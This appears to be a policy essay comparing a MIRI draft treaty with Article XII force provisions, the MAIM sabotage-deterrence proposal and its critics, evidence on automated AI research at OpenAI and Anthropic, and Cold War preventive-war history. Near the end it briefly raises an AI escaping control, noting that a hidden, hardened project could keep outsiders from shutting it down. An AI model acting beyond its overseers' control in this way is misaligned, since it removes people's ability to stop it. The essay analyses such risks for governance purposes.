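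Any single member may launch a Protective Action, such as an airstrike, without a vote, and the council reviews it afterwards. Ordering an inspection, by contrast, takes two governments at the outset.

Allowing an attack before a ruling seems backwards. Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines are short enough for states to wait, and they point out that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. They are right, but a treaty does affect the consequences an attacker faces. Under this one, the other members promise in advance not to punish a proper attack, and the later review may not restrain the strongest members. The draft does not define a "proactive" decision. If the term covers a finding against an attacker, the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves.

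Most treaties leave the threat of force unspoken. The drafters wrote it down because they think a clear threat deters better, and because other members can hold an attacker to written conditions. They rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter for legal authority, though it is disputed whether that right extends so far.

A country cannot escape enforcement by leaving the treaty. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After that, it is in the same position as a country that never joined.

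### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a country outside the treaty has bought smuggled chips. American analysts notice a new building there drawing about 10 megawatts and conclude that it holds roughly 10,000 H100s. The country's government says the building is for weather forecasting.

The complaint procedure does not apply, because it covers only disputes between members. The council can ask the country for information and propose an inspection, but the country has no duty to reply within five days or admit inspectors within 24 hours. The members do control supply. The draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop renting computing power to them. That would keep the site from growing but would not affect the 10,000 chips already there.

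The members could also offer to let the country join. Countries that join may keep their chips and use them under supervision, so the government could end the crisis by signing the treaty and letting inspectors in. If the building really is for weather forecasting, the country would lose very little. This is probably the best feature of the draft, because it gives a country outside the treaty a better option than surrender.

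Suppose the government refuses, and a month later an intercepted message suggests that a large training run began a week earlier. If the message is true, the run has already passed 10^24 FLOP and, in the view of the treaty's members, the presumption about intent applies. If the message is a boast or a mistake, the chips are running weather forecasts. Satellite images of the building would look much the same in either case.

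American officials find the intercept convincing and Chinese officials do not. The council is deadlocked, and the crisis could go wrong in two ways. The United States might wait for better evidence while the run continues, or it might declare the situation time-sensitive, skip the remaining sanctions and the Security Council, destroy the site and publish its statement the same evening. China has promised not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but it can argue that this attack was not one. The country under attack and its allies outside the treaty have made no such promise. The council then reviews the attack, and the United States holds one of the two votes.

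The draft would be better if it defined credible evidence, required the attacker to show that evidence to an independent panel first, and specified how close to completion a training run must be to count as an emergency. These changes would not stop a frightened government from attacking, but they would make it easier to identify a reckless one.

### Chemical and nuclear treaties

Scher and colleagues borrowed much of their procedure from two older agreements. The first, the Chemical Weapons Convention, bans an entire class of weapons. The second, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, is meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading and relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

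| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a complaint | None in the treaty text | 10 days | 5 days |
| Short-notice inspection | Depends on each country's agreement with the IAEA | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | Needs the consent of every council member |
| Last step | The IAEA reports the country to the Security Council | The council takes the case to the UN | Any member may use force |
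| Notice to leave | 3 months | 90 days | 12 months, and the country gives up its large clusters |

The inspection rules are the most useful comparison between the draft treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A suspected country needs a large majority to stop an inspection under the convention, but may need only one ally to stop one under the draft. Copying the convention's rule would remove the worst obstacle on paper, but the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

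Neither older treaty authorises a member to attack another country. As precedents for Article XII, Scher and colleagues mostly cite things states have done, such as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, rather than clauses states have agreed to. They also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which provides for military action but leaves the decision to the Security Council.

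Scher and colleagues want stronger enforcement than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides because that treaty has not stopped every country from getting the bomb. It has 191 parties and is usually credited with keeping the number of nuclear powers small, but India, Pakistan and Israel built the bomb without joining. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme. The world has survived these four exceptions. If Scher and colleagues are right that it would not survive even one with superintelligence, a clause like Article XII is hard to avoid. If the danger is closer to that of nuclear weapons, the older treaties' procedure of referring violations to the UN is preferable.

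### Other kinds of teeth

The draft's commentary includes some alternatives to bombing. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Countries could also put their most important clusters in a third state, which could confiscate them if the owner quit the treaty. Any of these would make force less necessary, since the means of stopping a project would be in place before a dispute began. But chip controls that can withstand tampering by a capable state are probably years away, and few governments would want a rival to be able to shut down their clusters.

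Other proposals would give an international body the power to stop a project. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped draft, would have banned AI development above a fixed amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes letting developers pass the threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. Such an order would have real force against a company whose government supports the treaty, but much less against a government that ignores it.

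How much punishment a treaty needs depends on what each side wants. If both governments prefer a mutual halt to a race, each mainly needs proof that the other has stopped. If each would rather race ahead while the other keeps its word, each must also fear the consequences of cheating. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security in November, Martin and Kelly (2026) take the hopeful view that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Their model emphasizes proof, which is appropriate if they are correct about the incentives.

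Daley is less sure that the two countries have a common interest. If a lead in AI turns out to be temporary, both gain from advance warning of each other's large training runs, and a modest deal to declare and monitor them might hold. But the leading country has no reason to accept monitoring if its lead could become permanent, and an inspection system would not give it one.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Economic pressure is easier to reverse than an airstrike and less likely to kill anyone, but it is slow and would be of little use against a training run already under way.

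Many people in Washington don't want any enforceable limits on AI. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but warns against letting them drift towards such limits, which other countries could use to catch up. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a cautionary example, while Scher and colleagues cite it as a model because it made the great powers scrap dozens of warships. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue that followed the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi to remain a modest exchange of technical practice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that at least a year or two of work will lead to a layered set of expert and political channels rather than one treaty.

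The first stage of MIRI's suggested path is similar to this. Both countries would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, start tracking chips at home and share limited information. The main disagreement is over whether limits should ever follow.

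## Could rival powers deter each other by threatening sabotage?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. This could begin without an agreement, whereas MIRI's treaty would work only if the United States and China both signed it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper also discusses how to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and how to keep the United States competitive, but the threat of sabotage has attracted most of the criticism.

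### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a government that learns a rival is close to superintelligence. The government is in danger whether or not the rival controls its AI, so they predict it will damage the project rather than wait to find out. Once every power expects this, a bid for dominance is not worth starting, because rivals would wreck it before it succeeded.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence by sabotage against its critics. They think sabotage is feasible because AI development depends on huge buildings and a fragile chip supply, and because most laboratories have lax security. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money they would rather spend on the race.

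A worried government would escalate one stage at a time, from spying towards wider hostilities, giving the target a chance to back down at each stage. David Abecassis adds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the government may need the early stages to learn how well the milder methods work.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff will arise by default but could easily go wrong, so they suggest ways to make it more stable. They say governments should explain in advance what they would not tolerate and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. Governments should also build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and give rivals enough access to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots, perhaps through checks on where chips are and, later, AI-assisted inspections.

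Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments should avoid making their own AI projects too hard to sabotage. In their view, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Being able to disable a rival's data centre gives it a less drastic option.

The idea that rival powers could deter each other by threatening sabotage is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and the two need different evidence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the forecast into three claims: that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it will be willing to sabotage American projects, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Even if all three are true, encouraging this kind of deterrence might be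 unwise.

### Disruption instead of retaliation

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAD, each side refrains from attacking because the other would still have enough weapons left to destroy it in return. Neither has to stop the other from building missiles. Under MAIM, a state attacks first, and its target is the rival's AI project. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, a threat to make an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, a threat to make the other side regret the action even if it succeeds. MAIM is mostly denial and becomes punishment only at the last stage, when the attacker moves on to targets unrelated to AI.

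This makes waiting more dangerous. A government with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can take time to check whether a warning is real, because it can still retaliate afterwards. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may lose its only chance to act if it waits. Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, an earlier paper by Mazarr and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

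In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, and doubt that MAIM has any of them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and everyone knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this.

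Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong tests, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They are right about some of the tests, since a government that sabotages an unfinished project does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. But the government still has to detect the project, recognise when to act and succeed, and its rival has to believe beforehand that it will succeed.

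### What rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other's AI closely enough for deterrence to work. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is racing ahead, and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new way of designing models and do nothing while China takes an unbeatable lead.

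Arnold expects governments to rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres when judging a rival's progress. These are relatively easy to count, but progress may come from better algorithms, designs or use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, at far lower cost than comparable American models, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold also points out that at least a dozen American laboratories work on leading models, often at several sites. He adds that spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets.

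DeepSeek is good evidence that a capable model can surprise a foreign government. It is weaker evidence that a bid for superintelligence could, because thousands of AIs doing research would need a great deal of computing power, which is harder to hide. But a data centre running AIs that do research may look the same from outside as one running chatbots.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would be frightened and badly informed in either case, but MAIM gives them a standing plan to act on bad information. Because letting rivals see a promising project invites sabotage, MAIM also gives the government developing it a strong reason to conceal the project or, as Arnold suggests, to spread false reports that it is behind.

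Hendrycks and Khoja's other answer is inspections and similar kinds of openness. Abecassis objects that this is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win access to the rival's projects, but without that access a government can't tell when to carry out the threat. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be a form of blackmail, which states have good reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja do not really solve this problem. If both governments already wanted inspections, the plan would no longer be circular, but there would be much less need for threats.

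### Vague lines and late lines

MAIM also needs redlines, limits whose crossing would bring a forceful response. The main redline Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an intelligence recursion, in which AI builds its own successors. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because such AI might give its owner a decisive weapon before a rival could notice and respond. He also thinks the line is too blurred, because developers hand research over to AI a little at a time, which strategists call salami slicing, and no single step clearly justifies an attack.

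Drawing the line earlier, at a certain level of ability, would have problems too. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research as well, even if nobody intends it. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can keep improving it after the main training run. Another government would have to judge all this from abroad.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the objection about vagueness, which is that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Laws use words like "reasonable" and still change how people behave. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Nobody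 has published a precise rule for shooting them down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never be shot down.

So deterrence doesn't require a precise redline. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because Russia loses little by keeping a drone at home, while a company that stops automating its research may lose its business to a competitor. If every step forward is profitable and the redline is vague, someone may well cross it before learning where it is.

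Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to the worry about acting too late is weaker. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. If it took only days or weeks, as Abecassis fears, there would be no time for gradual escalation. Even a few months might be tight, since the attacker has to detect the recursion, try the milder methods, find out whether they worked and give the other side time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja add that better transparency would allow governments to agree on earlier lines. That is probably true, but it assumes that governments have already solved the problem of access.

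Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, and acting then would give a government more room for error. But an earlier line would forbid much of the development that MAIM is meant to allow, and it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Failed and anonymous attacks

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work reliably, since a developer might repair the damage or move its training elsewhere. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the work, but he had not yet seen it halt AI development. He concedes that the sample is small. Players in a simulated crisis may also behave differently from governments in a real one, and the exercises can't settle the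 engineering question of how much damage a real project could survive.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A developer that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If a government ignores repeated warnings and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a project and gain information, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter a government that badly wants to win.

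Attributing sabotage is another difficulty, because advanced AI could imitate the methods of another country's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, since the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. They are right about sabotage meant only to stop a project, because it can ruin a training run even if no one knows who did it.

But they also want to use early attacks to tell the target that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack does this poorly. The target may think that its software had a bug, or blame the wrong country. Even if it guesses correctly, it may not know which activity prompted the attack or what would end the attacks. A government that uses sabotage as a signal therefore has to give up some deniability, which makes the attack riskier.

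Fear of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja's best example of a successful vague threat is the American threat to retaliate for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This example weakens their case, because if such threats do protect infrastructure, they may protect American data centres as well.

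### The cost of giving up

In the RAND critique, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise the more basic objection that a state that halts its AI programme bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the programme either way. It may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

A simple calculation shows when this is true. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the logic. Suppose that a state values success at 100 and restraint at 0, and that being sabotaged costs it 20. Let *p* be the probability that sabotage works. On average, racing is then worth:

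100(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 100 − 120*p*

This is above zero as long as *p* is below 100/120, so the state races unless sabotage works more than about 83% of the time. In general, if a state gains *W* from success, loses *C* if sabotaged and gains *R* from restraint, deterrence requires *p* to be greater than (*W* − *R*)/(*W* + *C*).

| Value of success | Cost of being sabotaged | Value of restraint | Sabotage deters if it works more than |
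|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 83% of the time |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 50% of the time |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% of the time |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Nothing short of certainty deters |
| 100 | 20 | −50 | Even certainty does not deter |

The fourth row is the case the RAND critique describes. If a state would lose only the project to sabotage, and would gain nothing by holding back, then even a 1% chance of success is worth taking.

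Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state which races also pays to protect its project and faces growing pressure from its rivals. In the table, this increases the loss from being sabotaged, which makes deterrence easier. But that loss has to rise from 20 to 100 to lower the required success rate from 83% to 50%. Raising the value of restraint to 40 has the same effect. A government could do that by halting its own project too, or by sharing the benefits of safer AI, and neither is likely to start a war.

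If one state holds back while its rival races, restraint may be worth much less than zero to that state. At −50, as in the last row, it would rather pursue its own project and be sabotaged than let its rival continue alone. MAIM therefore works much better if both sides stop at the same point. A leading power that sabotages others while continuing its own project gives them a strong reason to keep trying.

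Fear of losing control of AI makes deterrence easier. Suppose an undisturbed project has a 30% chance of ending in a loss of control, which the state values at −100. Completing the project is then worth 40 on average rather than 100, and sabotage has to work only 67% of the time to deter the state. Leaders who think the danger is negligible will be harder to deter.

The calculation treats governments as indifferent to risk, but as Abecassis points out, leaders often avoid gambles that are favorable on average. It also treats the race as a single attempt. If sabotage works 80% of the time and a state can try three times, it has about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, although it may suffer losses from each failure.

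The RAND objection is correct for a state that gains nothing from restraint and loses nothing more from sabotage, but not every state is in that position. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that threats can change a state's calculation. They are less convincing when they say that no state would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences, because the gains they describe would give a state an enormous reason to try.

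Delaney roughly estimated a 70% chance that the first of his three claims is true, and a 60% chance for each of the others if the earlier ones hold. Together, these give about a 25% chance that this dynamic will delay AI development by at least six months. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that even someone who takes the logic seriously shouldn't count on it. The estimate also covers any such delay, whether it comes from a stable peace or a dangerous exchange of attacks.

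### Would anyone see the line being crossed?

By late 2026, governments had much better evidence on whether an intelligence recursion could serve as a redline. Hendrycks and Khoja define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from research in which AI assists people. By that definition, OpenAI had not crossed the line as of November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still considered humans central to AI development, though some researchers were using as much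 as $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

A foreign analyst who knew all these figures would still have to decide what counts as "fully autonomous". It might mean that agents complete 95% of short tasks, or that they can manage a project lasting several months. A company could also keep a few people to approve the agents' decisions and then deny that its research was fully autonomous, even if those people rarely changed anything and the work would go almost as fast without them.

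METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had far better access to Anthropic than a foreign government could expect. Its staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks between August and October, conducting about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration.

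That is strong evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. It is much less useful for deciding whether to attack, because a figure of 1.3 would suggest modest help from better tools, while 3 might suggest something more dangerous had begun.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If security is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a foreign spy might read the unredacted documents. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Stealing the documents would not resolve that uncertainty.

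METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's milder, early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could discuss that disagreement over several weeks, but hostile governments might have to settle a similar one in a crisis, with each suspecting the other of lying.

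Measurement may also get harder as the line gets closer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software task that AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In the rest of the title, they warn that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR had found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The trend could slow for reasons that nobody has yet seen, but governments may not have long to agree on a better line.

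An outside state could probably tell that AI was doing much of a rival's research and, given enough time, that progress had become ten times faster. It is unlikely to be able to identify the point in between when the research stopped needing people. If progress were ten times faster and a government took three months to notice, its rival would already have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A recursion is therefore a poor trigger for an attack by itself, although it is a good reason for alarm.

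### Harder targets instead of open ones

The same evidence partly supports Mazarr's alternative to MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. OpenAI's uneven results fit his view. METR's estimate fits it less well, because gradual but accelerating progress could still quickly open a large gap between countries.

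Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would try to keep up with the other while dispersing, concealing and protecting its own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient. If sabotage has little chance of working, a rival has less reason to try it. This approach is closer to how nuclear deterrence worked, and the opposite of the MAIM advice to leave large projects exposed.

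But resilience does not protect anyone from an AI that nobody controls. If a well-hidden and well-defended project loses control of its AI, its precautions against sabotage may also prevent outsiders from shutting the AI down.

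## When have governments considered force against a new weapon and held back?

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan as a choice between world peace and world destruction. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all nuclear work dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest.

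Baruch wanted international ownership partly because it would make cheating easier to spot. If the Authority alone could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know it was a violation without having to work out what the owner intended. MIRI's presumption about large training runs serves much the same purpose.

Baruch also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or running a dangerous project without a licence. He did not specify the penalties, which could have included atomic attack, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). He thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate, so he insisted that no great power be able to veto punishment.

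The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working. The Americans could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections could have shown an attacker where to strike. The United States and its allies also dominated the UN, so Moscow expected that, without its veto, its rivals would control any punishment.

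Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm first and trust Soviet courts to punish Soviet violators.

In December the commission backed the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect. A better-drafted plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and that forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

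Baruch may also have fought too hard over the veto. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council agreed. This is a good argument about a veto over punishment, but it doesn't apply to a veto over inspections, like the one in MIRI's draft, because that veto can stop the other members from learning that anyone has cheated.

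### What did Russell advocate?

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was famous for opposing the First World War, but he thought a few wars were justified. In September 1945 he wrote to a friend that he expected a war that would begin with the destruction of London and leave no civilised people alive. He said that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

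He soon came close to advocating it. In a magazine article that October, he proposed that the United States lead a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find". Russell's letter *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* says that after Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, he urged an alliance to threaten Russia with war unless it joined and allowed inspections. He added that he did not expect the Russians to yield without a war. He thought Western Europe would lose its civilisation for centuries as a result, but that the war would be worthwhile "even at such a price".

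Bertrand Russell's best-known statement on preventive war came in November 1948, when he answered a question at Westminster School in London. If Russia kept up its aggressive policy, he saw three possibilities: war before it had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. One newspaper quoted him as saying that the West must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or lie down and be governed. Biographers have repeated that quotation, but Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, found no such sentence in the typescript or the published text.

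Russell's later accounts contradicted each other. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, and he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He explained that he had wanted to put pressure on Moscow, and that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to carry it out. When a reader pointed out the contradiction, Russell said he had completely forgotten ever favouring such threats. That is hard to believe, because he had defended the policy in print several times during the 1950s.

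Blitz argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent a war. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately and named no condition it could meet to avoid attack. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell did publicly support "a form of preventive war", though usually in the hope that Moscow would give way.

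Blitz is right that the condition matters and that reporters left it out. But in the letter to Marseille, Russell expected the threat to fail and was ready to fight anyway, so the condition hardly moderates what he wrote there. Yudkowsky's proposal is also conditional, and readers have argued about it in much the same way.

Russell was also a poor forecaster. In another 1948 essay he listed six possible futures. He most wanted the two blocs to divide the world and leave each other alone, and his second choice was an early war that America won. He thought the first unlikely and expected a war. He considered a Soviet return to capitalism too improbable to rank. The two blocs coexisted for four decades, and then Soviet communism collapsed.

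In 1947, the American diplomat George Kennan had recommended a better alternative, the patient containment of Soviet expansion. He warned that public threats could leave Moscow unable to back down without humiliation, even when it wanted to. As Blitz notes, Russell never answered this argument.

### Why America did not strike first

Some American officials also wanted to strike first. *What Are We Waiting For* describes how Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, called for preventive war in a speech in Boston on 25 August 1950. He praised the American revolutionaries as "aggressors for freedom" and wanted his own generation to be aggressors for peace. The government disowned the speech within two days.

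It had already rejected the idea in April of that year, in NSC-68, the document that set out its Cold War strategy. NSC-68 warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt the war was just. It added that even victory would do little to win the ideological struggle.

The United States held back for practical reasons as well as on principle. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it had just 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later. Its planners didn't know where many Soviet atomic sites were, and the sites were spread over a huge country. They expected any attack to start a general war in which the Soviet army would overrun much of Europe and millions would die.

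American officials were also complacent. One war plan assumed that the US nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence and more alarm about Soviet progress could have made a strike a realistic option. Inspections may therefore fail to calm a crisis, because what a government learns from them can either reassure it or show it that time is running out.

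The arms race that Baruch and Russell feared followed, but without the war Russell expected. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### China's bomb

Fifteen years later, American leaders faced a similar choice over China, this time with far more weapons of their own. In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser told the director of the CIA that Kennedy's two main concerns were Cuba and China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote the head of the American arms control agency as saying that Kennedy had been willing to "consider politically dangerous moves" to coerce China. The National Security Archive (2001), where both historians worked, reports that Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary raids, and that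 American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan.

American officials knew little about the Chinese weapons programme they would be attacking. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, an American intelligence estimate of July 1963 published by the Office of the Historian, reported that new photographs showed a more ambitious programme than analysts had expected, but that gaps in the evidence were still too large for them to judge its present state.

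That month Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban. Kennedy had also told him to explore joint action against China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson think that meant military action if necessary, while the historian Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had nothing specific in mind. The Soviet government agreed only to the test ban.

In October a State Department study argued that the danger was smaller than Kennedy feared. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study's author expected the United States to keep an overwhelming nuclear advantage even if China built intercontinental missiles. The study predicted that China would continue what it was already doing, such as fighting small border wars and supporting revolutionaries, and concluded that "present policies require no change". Secretary of State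 Dean Rusk received it favourably. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the following month.

The study's forecast held up well. Mao kept a small arsenal, and China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) quotes him as seeing little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". His restraint had more to do with money than with peaceful intentions, since Chinese leaders also prepared extensively for nuclear war. In March 1969 Chinese troops probably started a deadly clash with Soviet forces on a disputed river island. The study had predicted this kind of small border conflict, but with an American ally as the opponent.

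It led Moscow to consider the attack it had declined to discuss six years earlier. According to a National Security Archive account quoted in National Review, the Soviet government used a KGB officer, Boris Davydov, to sound out how Americans would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* cites other American intelligence reports indicating that Soviet leaders were considering such a strike.

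The Soviet threat may have been a bluff, but Beijing took it seriously. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, and its leaders left the capital. The two governments opened border talks in October. If the Soviet aim was to get China to negotiate, the threat probably helped, but it also prompted the alert, and China kept its nuclear weapons.

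### North Korea in 1994

North Korea was a much smaller target. In 1994 it shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and began removing fuel that, according to Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, and Ashton Carter, a Pentagon official, prepared a plan to bomb the site. They later wrote, in an article quoted in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, that they had been highly confident of destroying the reactor without releasing radiation.

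They were much more worried about what North Korea would do next. The Pentagon estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American casualties in its first three months (The Week, *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war*). South Korea's defence minister told Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out" (National Security Archive, 2014).

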